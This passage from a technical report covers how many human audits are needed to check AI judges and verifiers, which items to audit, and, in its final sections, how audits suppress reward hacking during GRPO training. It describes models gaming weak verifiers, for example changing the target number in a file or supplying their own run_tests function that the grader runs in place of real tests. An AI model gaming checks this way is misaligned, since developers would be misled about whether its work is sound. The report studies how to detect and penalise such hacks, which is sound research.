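With p = 5%, μ = 2% and T = 100,000, the region gets about 100 audits, the hardest gap is 0.1, and the formula gives 200. Even an ideal agent, which follows the majority of the audits so far, chooses wrongly on about a quarter of the region's items and loses about 50. If the run is four times as long, the hardest gap shrinks to 0.05 and the loss doubles to about 100.

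This supports the claim about 1/√p only if the gap can shrink as the run gets longer. With a fixed gap of 0.1, the ideal agent's total loss would level off near 100.

The hard example also breaks an assumption behind the CESA-LinUCB bound. The bound assumes that an audit correctly labels an evaluator as reliable or unreliable with probability at least ½ + γ, where γ is fixed, but in the example this probability approaches ½ as T grows. The example therefore doesn't set a minimum for the problem the bound covers.

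A yes-or-no rule can improve much faster with the number of labels n when there is a fixed margin γ, meaning that every label is right with probability at least ½ + γ. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) shows that the rule's excess error then falls as D/n, apart from a logarithmic factor and the effect of γ, once n is large compared with D/γ². If some labels can be arbitrarily close to coin tosses, the excess error falls only as √(D/n), and no method can do better in the worst case.

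Applied to CESA-LinUCB, this means that the share of contexts where the trust model is wrong falls roughly as D ÷ (γ² × p × t). The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about ln(T), so the audit term becomes:

D × ln(T) ÷ (γ² × p)

CESA-LinUCB uses straight boundaries. For these, Massart and Nédélec prove that noisy labels make the extra logarithmic factor unavoidable, so ln²(T) is a safer estimate than ln(T). Either way, the audit term grows much more slowly than √T, so the paper's claim is wrong under its own assumption about audits, at least for long runs.

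In short runs, the original bound can still be smaller. With D = 21 and p = 5%, and ignoring γ and the constants, the new term becomes smaller only after about 50,000 rounds. It also depends more strongly on the audit rate, because halving p doubles it. For an average loss of 0.05 per round, the original rate requires about 8,400 audits and the faster one about 420, ignoring constants and logarithms. But a developer can't rely on the faster rate unless the fixed margin holds. For an evaluator who approves everything, the audit labels become mostly wrong as the agent improves.

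### Label-efficient prediction

The √(T/p) rate is much older than this work. In *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) studied a forecaster who predicts a sequence with the help of several experts. The forecaster sees the true value only on request and can make a limited number of requests. They worked out the lowest regret that any method can guarantee with a fixed number of requests. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* gives the minimum for M experts and k labels as:

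regret ≥ c × T × √(ln(M − 1) ÷ k)

Here c is a constant. Random audits give k = p × T labels, which turns this into c × √(T × ln(M − 1) ÷ p). That is the audit term for CESA-LinUCB with ln(M − 1) in place of D. With ten evaluators, ln(M − 1) is about 2.2, while D is 21 for 20 features. Learning where each evaluator is reliable may therefore take about ten times as many audits as learning which one is best overall.

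The goal that needs fewer audits is also weaker, because regret in label-efficient prediction compares the forecaster with the best single expert rather than with the truth. If the best evaluator is usually wrong about drug doses, a forecaster can match it and still have high latent regret.

A fixed audit rate isn't always necessary. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the forecaster's average regret can fall to zero even if the number of label requests grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. This result describes the long run, so it doesn't mean that 14 labels (the natural logarithm of a million) are enough for a million rounds. Matching a forecaster who sees every label is harder, and in the worst case takes labels on a fixed share of rounds. But if one expert is better than the others by at least Δ on average in every round, about √T/Δ² well-chosen labels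 are enough for T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a gap of 0.2, that is about 2.5% of a million rounds, but only 0.25% of a hundred million.

Even fewer labels can be enough when the margin is fixed. Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019) proved in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* that, over T rounds, on the order of D × ln²(T) chosen labels can keep a classifier's total expected errors within half an error of the best possible, however large T is. With D = 21 and a million rounds, that is about 4,000 labels, ignoring constant factors.

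An audit is worth more if it arrives in time to change the decision. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) considers queries that reveal the best action before the agent acts, as when a human reviewer decides whether a platform should remove a post. If the agent gets feedback only in the rounds with queries, the lowest possible regret is of the order of T/√k or T²/k², whichever is smaller, where T is the number of rounds and k the number of queries. With 50,000 queries in a million rounds, querying before acting reduces this from about 4,500 to 400. The agent may beat the best fixed action in the rounds with queries, which offsets some of its losses in other rounds. CESA-LinUCB doesn't get this benefit because its audits come after it acts and cover only the action it chose.

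### Why 5% was enough in the simulation

Ghasemi and Crowley also varied the audit rate in their simulation of ten artificial evaluators and 20 features. Below about 1%, the trust models failed to learn where each evaluator was reliable. Performance improved steeply up to about 5% and then levelled off, so they conclude that auditing one interaction in 20 is enough.

If these runs lasted 5,000 rounds, like the runs that tested different numbers of features, auditing 1% of rounds means about 50 audits and auditing 5% means about 250. The algorithm adjusts each trust model once per audit, so at 1% it had about 50 small adjustments to learn 20 numbers. In a run of a million rounds, 250 audits would be 0.025% of the rounds.

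The evaluators' lies were also common and blatant. The half-truthful evaluators reversed the reward in half of all contexts, so about 125 of the 250 audits would have been in contexts where they lied. If they had lied in only 2% of contexts, that number would have been about five.

The audit rate at which the levelling off begins may depend on the number of features. Ghasemi and Crowley consider the levelling off consistent with the 1/√p in their bound, but that formula has no point at which it levels off. Raising the audit rate from 1% to 5% divides the audit term by 2.2, and so does raising it from 5% to 25%. More likely, other sources of regret dominate once the trust models are good enough. In the bound, the audit term falls below the regret from learning the rewards when p exceeds (d + 1)/d², where d is the number of features. That threshold is 5.25% for 20 features, 11% for 10 and 1%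 for 100. Because the bound leaves out constants, the close match at 20 features could be a coincidence. Varying the audit rate and the number of features together would test this.

### A judge can at best halve the labels

Measuring a model's average accuracy is simpler than learning which evaluators to trust. If a model is right about 80% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 250 random audits, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 1,540. Using a judge's verdicts on the unaudited answers can reduce these numbers by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

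Dorner and colleagues proved that R² can't exceed one half if the judge is right about the model's answers no more often than the model is right about the questions. (The judge must also be right at least half the time.) Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90 of those 100 answers. The judge then makes ten mistakes, and there are only ten wrong answers to find:

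| Wrong answers the judge catches | Right answers it rejects | R² | Value of 100 audits with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 0.44 | 180 audits without it |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 0.20 | 125 audits without it |
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0 | 100 audits without it |

Even a judge that rejects every wrong answer also rejects an equal number of right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. As the model and judge approach perfect accuracy, the best case approaches 200 audits. Dorner and colleagues also proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method that uses only the scores can beat the prediction-powered estimate with the best λ.

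The limit rises if the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each audit worth up to four. A judge can be better than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model judges a weak one.

In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give a probability instead of a verdict increased the gain, but it was still below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

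*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found even smaller savings with newer models. Eight models judged one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, and the paper calculated how many human labels would be needed to measure each judge's error rates. Only six of the 56 pairs of judge and answering model needed fewer labels than auditing the answers directly. With the best pair, each label was worth 1.45 labels in a direct audit. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none of the 56 pairs saved any labels.

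Part of the problem is the correction that Choi and colleagues used. It divides by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so it magnifies every error in the estimates when J is small. The prediction-powered estimate avoids this because a poor judge gets a λ near zero.

The factor-of-two limit applies only to estimating an average, not to how much audits can improve the choice of which evaluator to believe on each unaudited answer.

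### Small audits can look too certain

A developer with few audits also needs to know how far to trust the estimate. The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which works well with thousands of items but not with dozens. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), these intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. If every item passes, or every item fails, the interval has zero width.

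Rare failures make this much worse. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are dangerous and a developer audits 50 at random. There is a 36% chance that none of the 50 is dangerous, in which case the usual interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate. Across repeated audits of this size, the interval would contain the true rate only about 64% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that are just as easy to calculate: the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a Beta(1, 1) prior. After 50 audits with no failures, both run from about 0% to 7%. In the example with a true rate of 2%, the Wilson interval contains that rate about 92% of the time, which is still short of 95% but far better than 64%.

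Bias correction has the same weakness, because when the judge is good, most of the differences it averages are zero. If the judge is right 95% of the time, 50 audits have an 8% chance of containing no mistakes. The usual interval would then imply that the judge certainly has no bias.

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measured this for a similar quantity, the difference between a model's scores on original and reworded test questions. When most differences were zero, the usual interval contained the true average in 91.3% of 50-item audits, rising to 94.7% with 200 items and 95.0% with 500. Intervals from Hoeffding's inequality contained the true average at least 99% of the time in every test, but they are very wide, extending 19 points either side of the estimate with 200 audits. Opoku and Banahene use them when there are fewer than 200 audits or fewer than 30 nonzero differences, though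 they describe these thresholds as practical guides, not universal limits.

### Audits needed for different aims

Except for the simulation, these figures assume random audits that are always right, and allow a 5% chance of error:

| Aim | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| Choose between evaluators that are 85% and 30% accurate in one context | 5 in that context, if their errors are independent |
| Get at least one audit in a region that holds 2% of items | 149 in total |
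| Tell an evaluator that is 60% accurate from one that is 40% accurate | 150 by Hoeffding's inequality, or about 65 by exact calculation |
| Do the same for ten evaluators at once | 265 by Hoeffding's inequality |
| Do the same for ten evaluators in a region that holds 2% of items | about 13,250 in total |
| Learn where ten artificial evaluators are reliable, using 20 features | about 250 in simulation, if the runs lasted 5,000 rounds |
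| Estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points | about 250, or at best half as many with a judge no more accurate than the model |
| Estimate the same accuracy to within 2 points | about 1,540, or at best half as many with such a judge |
| Show that fewer than 1% of answers are dangerous | 299, if none of them is dangerous |

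## Which items should be audited?

Most of these counts assume that a developer picks items at random. Picking them more carefully can give the same precision with fewer audits, but the best choice depends on the aim. Estimating average accuracy requires audits of every kind of answer, while a search for rare failures should focus on items where failures are likely.

### Uniform random audits

In a uniform design, a developer audits every item with the same probability, so the unweighted average of the audited items is an unbiased estimate of the average over all items. The developer can use the same audits to answer later questions, such as how a newly added evaluator performs or whether errors are concentrated in one subject. The design also doesn't depend on correctly predicting where the judge goes wrong.

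The weakness of random sampling is that small groups get few audits, and the exact number varies by chance. If a subject makes up 10% of the items, 500 random audits will usually include between 37 and 63 from it. *Stratified sampling* removes this variation by dividing the items into groups and fixing the number of audits in each. The simplest version sets these numbers in proportion to the size of each group, which here means 50 audits for the subject and 450 for the other items. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) uses this version because a better split depends on how much the errors vary within each group, and estimating that requires labels.

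### The standard-deviation rule

Suppose a judge has checked 10,000 answers. It is wrong about 2% of the 9,000 easy ones and 40% of the 1,000 hard ones, and it errs equally often when it approves and when it rejects. A developer can audit 500 of the answers and wants to know the model's overall accuracy.

An audit is more useful when its result is harder to predict from what the developer can already see, such as the judge's verdict and the subject. If a verdict has a chance e of being wrong, the standard deviation of the true label is √(e × (1 − e)). This is 0.14 for an easy answer and 0.49 for a hard one.

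Let W be a group's share of all the items, σ its standard deviation and n its number of audits. When audits cover only a small part of the collection, they contribute this much to the variance of the estimate:

Σ W² × σ² ÷ n

One more audit in a group reduces the variance by about W² × σ² ÷ n². When the audits are split 450 and 50, an extra audit of a hard answer reduces the variance about 12 times as much as an extra audit of an easy one. The developer can minimize the variance by moving audits to the hard group until one more audit would reduce it equally in either group, which happens when n is proportional to W × σ. Each item's probability of being audited is then proportional to its group's σ. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*.

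Here W × σ is 0.126 for the easy group and 0.049 for the hard one, so the 500 audits split into 360 and 140:

| Rule | Easy audits | Hard audits | Standard error of overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 450 | 50 | 0.91 points |
| In proportion to standard deviation | 360 | 140 | 0.78 points |
| In proportion to error rate | 155 | 345 | 1.05 points |

The standard-deviation rule cuts the variance by about a quarter, so 500 audits give the same precision as 680 uniform ones. The rule audits hard answers only 3.5 times as often as easy ones, even though the judge is 20 times as likely to be wrong about them. Auditing in proportion to the error rate does worse than uniform auditing because it audits too few of the easy answers, which make up 90% of the collection, to measure them well.

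The rule reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the variance of σ across items divided by the average of σ², so it gives no reduction if every item is equally uncertain.

The best way to allocate audits depends on what the developer wants to estimate, even with the same judge and items. Suppose the developer wants to know how much less accurate the model is on hard answers than on easy ones. Group size no longer matters, so the number of audits in each group should be proportional to σ alone, which gives 111 easy audits and 389 hard ones. This reduces the standard error of the difference from 7.0 points with uniform audits to 2.8.

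*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) turns this into a general method. The method works out how much each item's error would disturb the quantity of interest, then chooses the audit probabilities that minimise the total. One test used chest X-rays and a model's predictions to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below 40. The method was nearly as precise as a random sample with three times as many labels.

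### What if the uncertainty scores are wrong?

A developer doesn't know σ in advance. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposed auditing the items a model is uncertain about, and showed how to keep the resulting confidence intervals valid. Valid intervals can still be wide, though. If the judge is overconfident about the hard answers, only 5 of the 500 audits might go to them, and the variance would then be six times as large as with uniform auditing.

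Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this problem in real data, including texts that GPT-4o had labelled with a stated confidence. Their solution is to mix the uniform and targeted designs. They estimate the judge's errors from an initial set of labels, consider how wrong those estimates could be, and pick the mixture with the lowest worst-case variance. With few initial labels the mixture stays close to uniform, and it moves towards the targeted design as the estimates improve. In their tests it was almost never worse than either design alone. The theoretical guarantee applies to large samples, and the mixture can end up too close to either design if the allowance for error in the estimates is set badly.

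### Learning the rule while auditing

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, learn the standard deviations as the audits come in. Their method, AAELI, estimates an average over a stream of items. With a target of auditing 20% of them, it works as follows:

1. It audits 20% of items at random until it has at least 30 human labels.
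2. It trains a model on the audited items to predict the human label and how much that label varies, based on the outputs of several cheap AI judges. It retrains this model every 50 items.
3. It gives each new item an audit probability proportional to the predicted standard deviation, scaled to average 20%. No item's probability can fall below 5%.
4. It updates its estimate after every item and stops when the interval around the estimate is narrow enough.

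The 5% minimum means that no audited item counts for more than 20 items. It also ensures that the method keeps auditing items it rates as safe.

One test measured how often a stronger AI judge agreed with people on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. AAELI needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 0.10 wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. For an interval of the same width, it needed 15% fewer labels on news articles and 17% fewer on headlines. The best competing method in each case was the robust method of Li and colleagues. They designed it for a fixed number of labels, and Gao and colleagues adapted it for early stopping.

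Choosing better items accounts for only part of these savings. In a simulation that changed only the audit rule, AAELI's learned rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform auditing. When the audits stayed uniform and only the statistical method changed, AAELI needed 36% fewer labels than standard prediction-powered inference. A developer who audits uniformly can therefore still save many labels by using a better statistical method.

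### Why not audit where judges disagree?

The same simulation tested two shortcuts that don't require learning from audits. Auditing items where the cheap judges' average verdict was undecided did about as well as uniform auditing, but auditing items where the judges disagreed with one another did much worse.

The simulated judges disagreed mainly because each had its own random noise, so their disagreement was a poor guide to how uncertain the human label was. Varying the audit probability for reasons unrelated to that uncertainty adds variance. For example, if all items are equally uncertain, auditing half of them with probability 2.5% and half with probability 7.5%, instead of all of them with probability 5%, raises the variance from auditing by a third.

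Another problem with real judges is that their shared errors produce no disagreement. A developer who audited only split votes would have missed the 29 wrong answers on which all the judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* agreed. Passing items to a different kind of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports only small gains from doing so.

Disagreement can still help identify which items to audit. On the 681 of 1,000 items where Kohli's nine judges were split, the majority was wrong about 37% of the time, compared with 9% when they were unanimous. The standard-deviation rule would therefore audit split votes about 1.7 times as often as unanimous ones, but it would still audit the unanimous ones.

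If a developer only wants to know which of two evaluators is more accurate, it's best to audit answers on which they disagree, because auditing an answer on which they agree can't favour either. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 answers, a random audit of 50 will include only about five disputed answers. Auditing 50 disputed answers would provide ten times as much evidence, but it wouldn't show how often both evaluators are wrong about the same answer.

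### Stopping early

A developer who audits one item at a time will want to stop as soon as the result is clear. Ordinary 95% intervals are not valid for this, because their 5% chance of error applies to a single look at the data. With ten equally spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually reject even a true hypothesis.

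A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one computed after each item, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The developer can therefore stop at any point and use the latest interval.

AAELI builds its sequence of intervals with the kind of betting described earlier for finding weak groups. It starts with a stake of 1 against each of 401 candidate values for the average, from 0 to 1. After each item, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest candidate whose stake is below 20. The bets against the true average stay fair even though earlier results influence which items are audited, because AAELI sets each audit probability before the label is known and then corrects for it, as AIPW does.

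This freedom makes the interval wider. After 10,000 items in the simulation, AAELI's confidence sequence was about 0.054 wide, while an interval calculated only once, at the end, was 0.034 wide. Width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so closing that gap would take roughly 2.5 times as many labels. A developer who already knows how many audits they will do is better off waiting until the end and calculating one ordinary interval.

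### Finding rare failures

A small random audit can easily miss rare failures altogether, as the earlier example of dangerous answers showed. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran into this problem when estimating how often fine-tuned models fail. When the researchers labeled direct random samples of the models' outputs, they found no failures for most of the models.

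*Importance sampling* audits suspicious items more often and corrects for this with inverse-probability weights. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combined it with stratified sampling and tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong 1% of the time. With 100 labels, the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate was about nine times smaller than with random sampling. The gain depends on having a good measure of suspicion. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding stratification made it about 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.

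The greatest danger in targeting suspicious items is a kind of failure that doesn't look suspicious. In the tests of *Amplify, Locate, Estimate*, importance sampling gave estimates far below the true count when the targeted sample missed many kinds of failure. Sometimes its estimates were far too high, because one rare failure turned up once and carried a huge weight. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits the weights by drawing part of the sample from the original distribution. If that part is a fifth, each audited item counts for at most five times as much as it would in a random sample.

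A developer who wants to find a weakness, but doesn't need to know how common it is, can ignore the weights and choose each item based on the results so far. The auditor that Zhou and colleagues tested on clinical notes works this way. Such a search can't provide an average, and passing a poor search is little evidence that a system is sound. In another experiment, they planted a weakness in chemistry in a system that answered science questions. Audit designs fixed in advance, including one that sampled evenly across subjects, often passed the system. An auditor given the location of the weakness could prove it existed with 15 to 25 labels.

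The most useful audits for a trust model are near the boundary between contexts where an evaluator is reliable and contexts where it isn't. If the model gives an evaluator a well-supported trust score of 0.95 on everyday facts, auditing another everyday fact will hardly change that score. But an audit in a context where the score could plausibly be 0.3 or 0.8 may determine whether the developer uses the evaluator there.

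### Choosing the best of several systems

Developers often need to know which system is best but don't need precise scores. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen et al., 2026) studies this problem for services such as customer support. An AI judge scores every case cheaply, but its bias can differ between systems. A human can audit any case at a higher cost.

They use a version of the two-world argument to prove that judge scores alone aren't enough. They also prove that a plain average of the audited cases can converge to the wrong value if the judge's score affects which cases the developer audits.

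Their method, PP-LUCB, estimates each system's quality by adding a correction from the audits to its average judge score. It builds a confidence sequence around each estimate and repeats these steps:

1. Find the leader, which is the system with the highest estimate, and the challenger, which is the other system with the highest upper limit.
2. Stop if the leader's lower limit is above the challenger's upper limit.
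3. Otherwise, evaluate both systems on new cases.
4. Audit each case with a probability that rises with the expected gap between the judge's score and the human's, subject to a minimum.

Systems that have clearly fallen behind receive no more audits, even if their scores are still imprecise. This is the main difference from estimating every system's average.

The audit rule in the last step is close to the standard-deviation rule, but it uses the typical size of the gap rather than how unpredictable the gap is. If a judge always overrates one kind of case by exactly 0.2, PP-LUCB keeps auditing those cases after there is nothing left to learn from them. AAELI avoids this by first learning to correct the judge's predictions.

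In simulations with four systems, where an audit cost 20 times as much as a judge's score, targeted auditing cut the total cost by 48% to 50% compared with uniform auditing. When the best two systems succeeded 70% and 60% of the time, the cost fell from the equivalent of 1,552 judge scores to 809. The intervals in the paper's proof are too wide to have produced costs this low. Even with perfect knowledge of the judge's errors, telling the best two systems apart with the proof's intervals would take about 2,000 evaluations of each. The simulations therefore support the audit rule but don't show how much it would cost to get the proven guarantee.

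Having to learn where to audit also reduces the benefit of targeting. In another simulation, the variance of the judge's errors was five times as high in half of the cases as in the other half. Targeting saved 21% when the method was given this information in advance but only 8% when it had to estimate it from its own audits.

The results with real language models were mixed:

| Task | Systems | Result |
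|---|---|---|
| Assigning priorities to support tickets | 3 | Best system chosen in 40 of 40 trials |
| Choosing a design for handling a queue of tickets | 6, with two tied for best | One of the best two chosen in 75% of trials with 6% audited, and 85% with 50% audited |
| Finding the best chatbot on MT-Bench | 6 | Best model chosen in 32% of 40 trials |

The perfect result came from an easy test. All three systems were about equally accurate, and most of the differences in their scores came from a penalty for long outputs. A developer can measure length without audits. Ao and colleagues also report a 90% saving in audit costs on this task, which only reflects auditing 10% of cases instead of all of them.

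The queue test is more informative about close contests. The best designs scored 0.890 and the next best 0.876. Every run used all 500 evaluations without separating them. Auditing eight times as many cases raised the success rate by only ten points. The 32% result on MT-Bench is weak, since a random guess would have been right 17% of the time.

### How to split the budget

A sensible default is to choose half of the audited items at random and target the other half. Every item then keeps at least half the audit probability it would have under uniform sampling, so bad targeting can at most double the variance that comes from auditing. In the example of the overconfident judge, the variance would be about 45% higher than with uniform audits, instead of six times as high.

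Choosing some audits at random does little to weaken good targeting. Of 250 random audits in that example, about 225 would fall on easy answers and 25 on hard ones. The developer could still reach the best split of 360 easy and 140 hard answers by directing 135 of the remaining 250 audits to easy answers and 115 to hard ones.

Most of the random audits should come first, because the developer needs labels to learn which items to target. The random share can shrink once there is evidence that the targeting works, but it should never reach zero. Only random audits can reveal a problem where nobody thought to look, and they also show whether targeted audits find more errors than random ones do.

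The other half of the audits should depend on the aim. If the aim is to estimate an average, they should go to the items whose true labels are hardest to predict. If it is to choose between systems, they should go to the leading system and its closest challenger. For rare failures, they should go to the most suspicious items. During training, they might go to questions where few of the model's answers pass a quick check.

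To combine random and targeted audits in one estimate, the developer needs each item's total probability of being audited. An item with a 2.5% chance of a random audit and a separate 10% chance of a targeted one has a total probability of 1 − 0.975 × 0.90, or 12.25%. Ao and colleagues advise recording this number when deciding whether to audit the item, since it may be impossible to reconstruct after the audit rule has changed. They also recommend a minimum audit rate for each kind of case, because even with an overall rate of 10%, some languages or groups of customers may not be audited at all.

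## What happens when audits are used to train a language model?

ESA and CESA-LinUCB learned from artificial evaluators in simple simulations. Three projects from 2026 used verified labels to train real language models. In two of them, the evaluator is a *weak verifier*, a program that checks the model's work using little compute but can be fooled. The audit is a *strong verifier*, a more thorough program whose results count as correct in the experiments.

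Developers use weak verifiers in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. If the model passes the check without doing the task, training reinforces that behavior too.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two such cases in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. In Countdown-Code, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it writes both its expression and the target into a file. If asked to make 38 from 3, 5 and 7, it could write 3 + 5 + 7 and change the target to 15. In LeetCode, a set of programming problems, a response can include its own `run_tests` function, which the grader runs instead of the real tests.

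A *hack* is a response that passes the weak verifier but fails the strong one. For LeetCode, the strong verifier is the problem's real test suite. For Countdown-Code, it checks the expression against the original numbers and target. A correct response passes both verifiers, so any response that fails the weak one is wrong, and only those that pass it need auditing.

### How GRPO scores a group of 16

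Both projects trained their models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model answers each prompt several times, and GRPO compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. An advantage further from zero changes the response's likelihood more.

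In the LeetCode experiment, each group has 16 responses. A pass gets a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure gets 0.5. Suppose a group contains four hacks that pass and 12 ordinary failures. The average reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.34, so each hack has an advantage of (3.5 − 1.25) ÷ 1.34 = 1.68, and each failure has an advantage of −0.56.

A pass gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other responses pass:

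| Passes in the group | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each pass | 3.75 | 2.56 | 1.68 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0 |

GRPO therefore reinforces a passing response nearly seven times as strongly when it is the only one in its group to pass as when it is one of 12. This is a problem on questions the model can't solve, because honest attempts fail and a hack can be the only response that passes.

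### Why a caught hack needs a penalty

If caught hacks were given the ordinary failure reward of 0.5, all 16 responses in the group with four hacks and 12 failures would have the same reward and an advantage of zero. The model would learn nothing from that group, while hacks in unaudited groups would still be reinforced.

Li and colleagues instead use a *reflected penalty*, which is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it:

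2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5

| Reward for each of the four hacks | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

The penalty exactly reverses the push toward hacking. Without it, an audited hack would get the failure reward of 0.5, which can discourage hacking only if the group also contains right answers. In a group of four hacks, four right answers and eight failures, that reward would give each hack an advantage of −0.56, because the right answers raise the average.

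The exact size of the penalty matters less, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales it. In a group of hacks and failures, giving hacks any reward below 0.5 makes training discourage them instead of encouraging them. In one LeetCode run, a penalty of −0.25 also suppressed hacking.

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

The developer also has to choose which groups to audit. Li and colleagues propose *low-pass auditing*, which audits whole groups in order from fewest passes to most, until the budget runs out.

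Suppose four groups of 16 have 1, 4, 8 and 12 passes, all of them hacks, and the developer can audit 33% of the 25 passes, or 8.25 on average. Low-pass auditing checks the two smallest groups, which takes five audits. The remaining 3.25 are not enough for the group with eight passes, so it audits that group with a probability of 3.25/8, or 41%. The table compares this with giving every group a 33% chance of an audit, which costs the same. It adds up the advantages of all the hacks in each group:

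| Hacks in the group | No audits | Low-pass auditing, on average | Random groups, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | −3.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6.7 | −6.7 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Total | 24.9 | −2.3 | 8.5 |

With low-pass auditing, the total is negative, so on balance training discourages hacks. When random groups are audited instead, the total stays positive, because each group has a 67% chance of keeping its push and a 33% chance of having it reversed, which on average leaves 34% of the original total. In this example, random audits would have to cover more than half of the passes to make the total negative.

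Real groups mix hacks with right answers. Li and colleagues prove that low-pass auditing still gives the lowest possible total among methods that audit whole groups, choose them only by their number of passes, and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that an audit is worth no more in a group with many passes than in one with few. They checked the result on 72 snapshots of real training data, scoring each in two ways. Low-pass auditing was the best of these methods in 123 of the 144 cases and very close to the best in the others.

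### Results on LeetCode

The LeetCode experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, from a point where 24% of its responses were hacks. Each run lasted 40 steps and produced 10,240 responses. The budget for partial audits was 33% of the weak passes. The table gives results for the last ten steps, as ranges over three runs (one run without audits):

| Passes audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks | Responses with their own tests |
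|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 98% |
| Random groups | −2.5 | 36–52% | 84–95% |
| Random single responses | −2.5 | 46–56% | 91–93% |
| Low-pass groups | −2.5 | 0–0.2% | 0.1–0.4% |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% | 2–43% |
| All | −2.5 | 0% | 0–0.1% |

Low-pass auditing nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps. It used 1,314 to 1,385 audits per run, about 13% of all responses, while auditing random groups used roughly twice as many. The number of audits is set as a share of the responses that pass, so it falls when hacks stop passing.

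The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. In single runs that gave caught hacks the failure reward, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left a hack rate of 46%, no better than the 42% from auditing eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left a hack rate of 0.04%. Under the failure reward, hacking also spread to groups where most responses passed, which made the groups with few passes a worse place to look for hacks.

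The last column of the table shows how often responses include their own tests, a habit that audits can miss. If such a response still solves the problem, the strong verifier marks it as correct and it keeps its full reward. On new problems, models trained with random group audits included their own tests in 94% of responses to the hardest third and 99% of responses to the easiest third. But only 32% and 2% were hacks, because the models solved most of the easier problems anyway. A developer who measured hacks on easy problems would hardly notice the habit.

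Removing the hacks didn't make the model better at programming. It solved about 60% of the hardest third of new problems after either low-pass or random group audits. Low-pass auditing mostly replaced hacks that falsely passed with real attempts that failed.

The method also needed enough audits. Auditing 20% of passes worked in both runs, but auditing 10% left hack rates of 40% and 45%. At 10%, a much heavier penalty of −11.5 reduced hacking only temporarily. The hack rate fell to about 2%, then rose to 10% by the end of the run and to 45% within ten steps when training was continued. In a fully audited group of hacks and failures, −11.5 produces practically the same advantages as −2.5, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying the change in the advantages by 3.1 after that division did work in one run with 10% of passes audited.

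In Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation, auditing 5% of rounds was enough, and each audit affected the agent's trust in all later feedback. In low-pass auditing, each audit changes the rewards in only one group, so the audited groups have to outweigh the unaudited ones at each stage of training.

### The cost of noisy corrections

The Countdown-Code experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, starting with 25% hacks and auditing 28% of passes. Low-pass auditing left 0.1% hacks in the last ten steps, compared with 50% for auditing random groups in a single run. This time, low-pass auditing also improved accuracy on new problems by 5.3 points.

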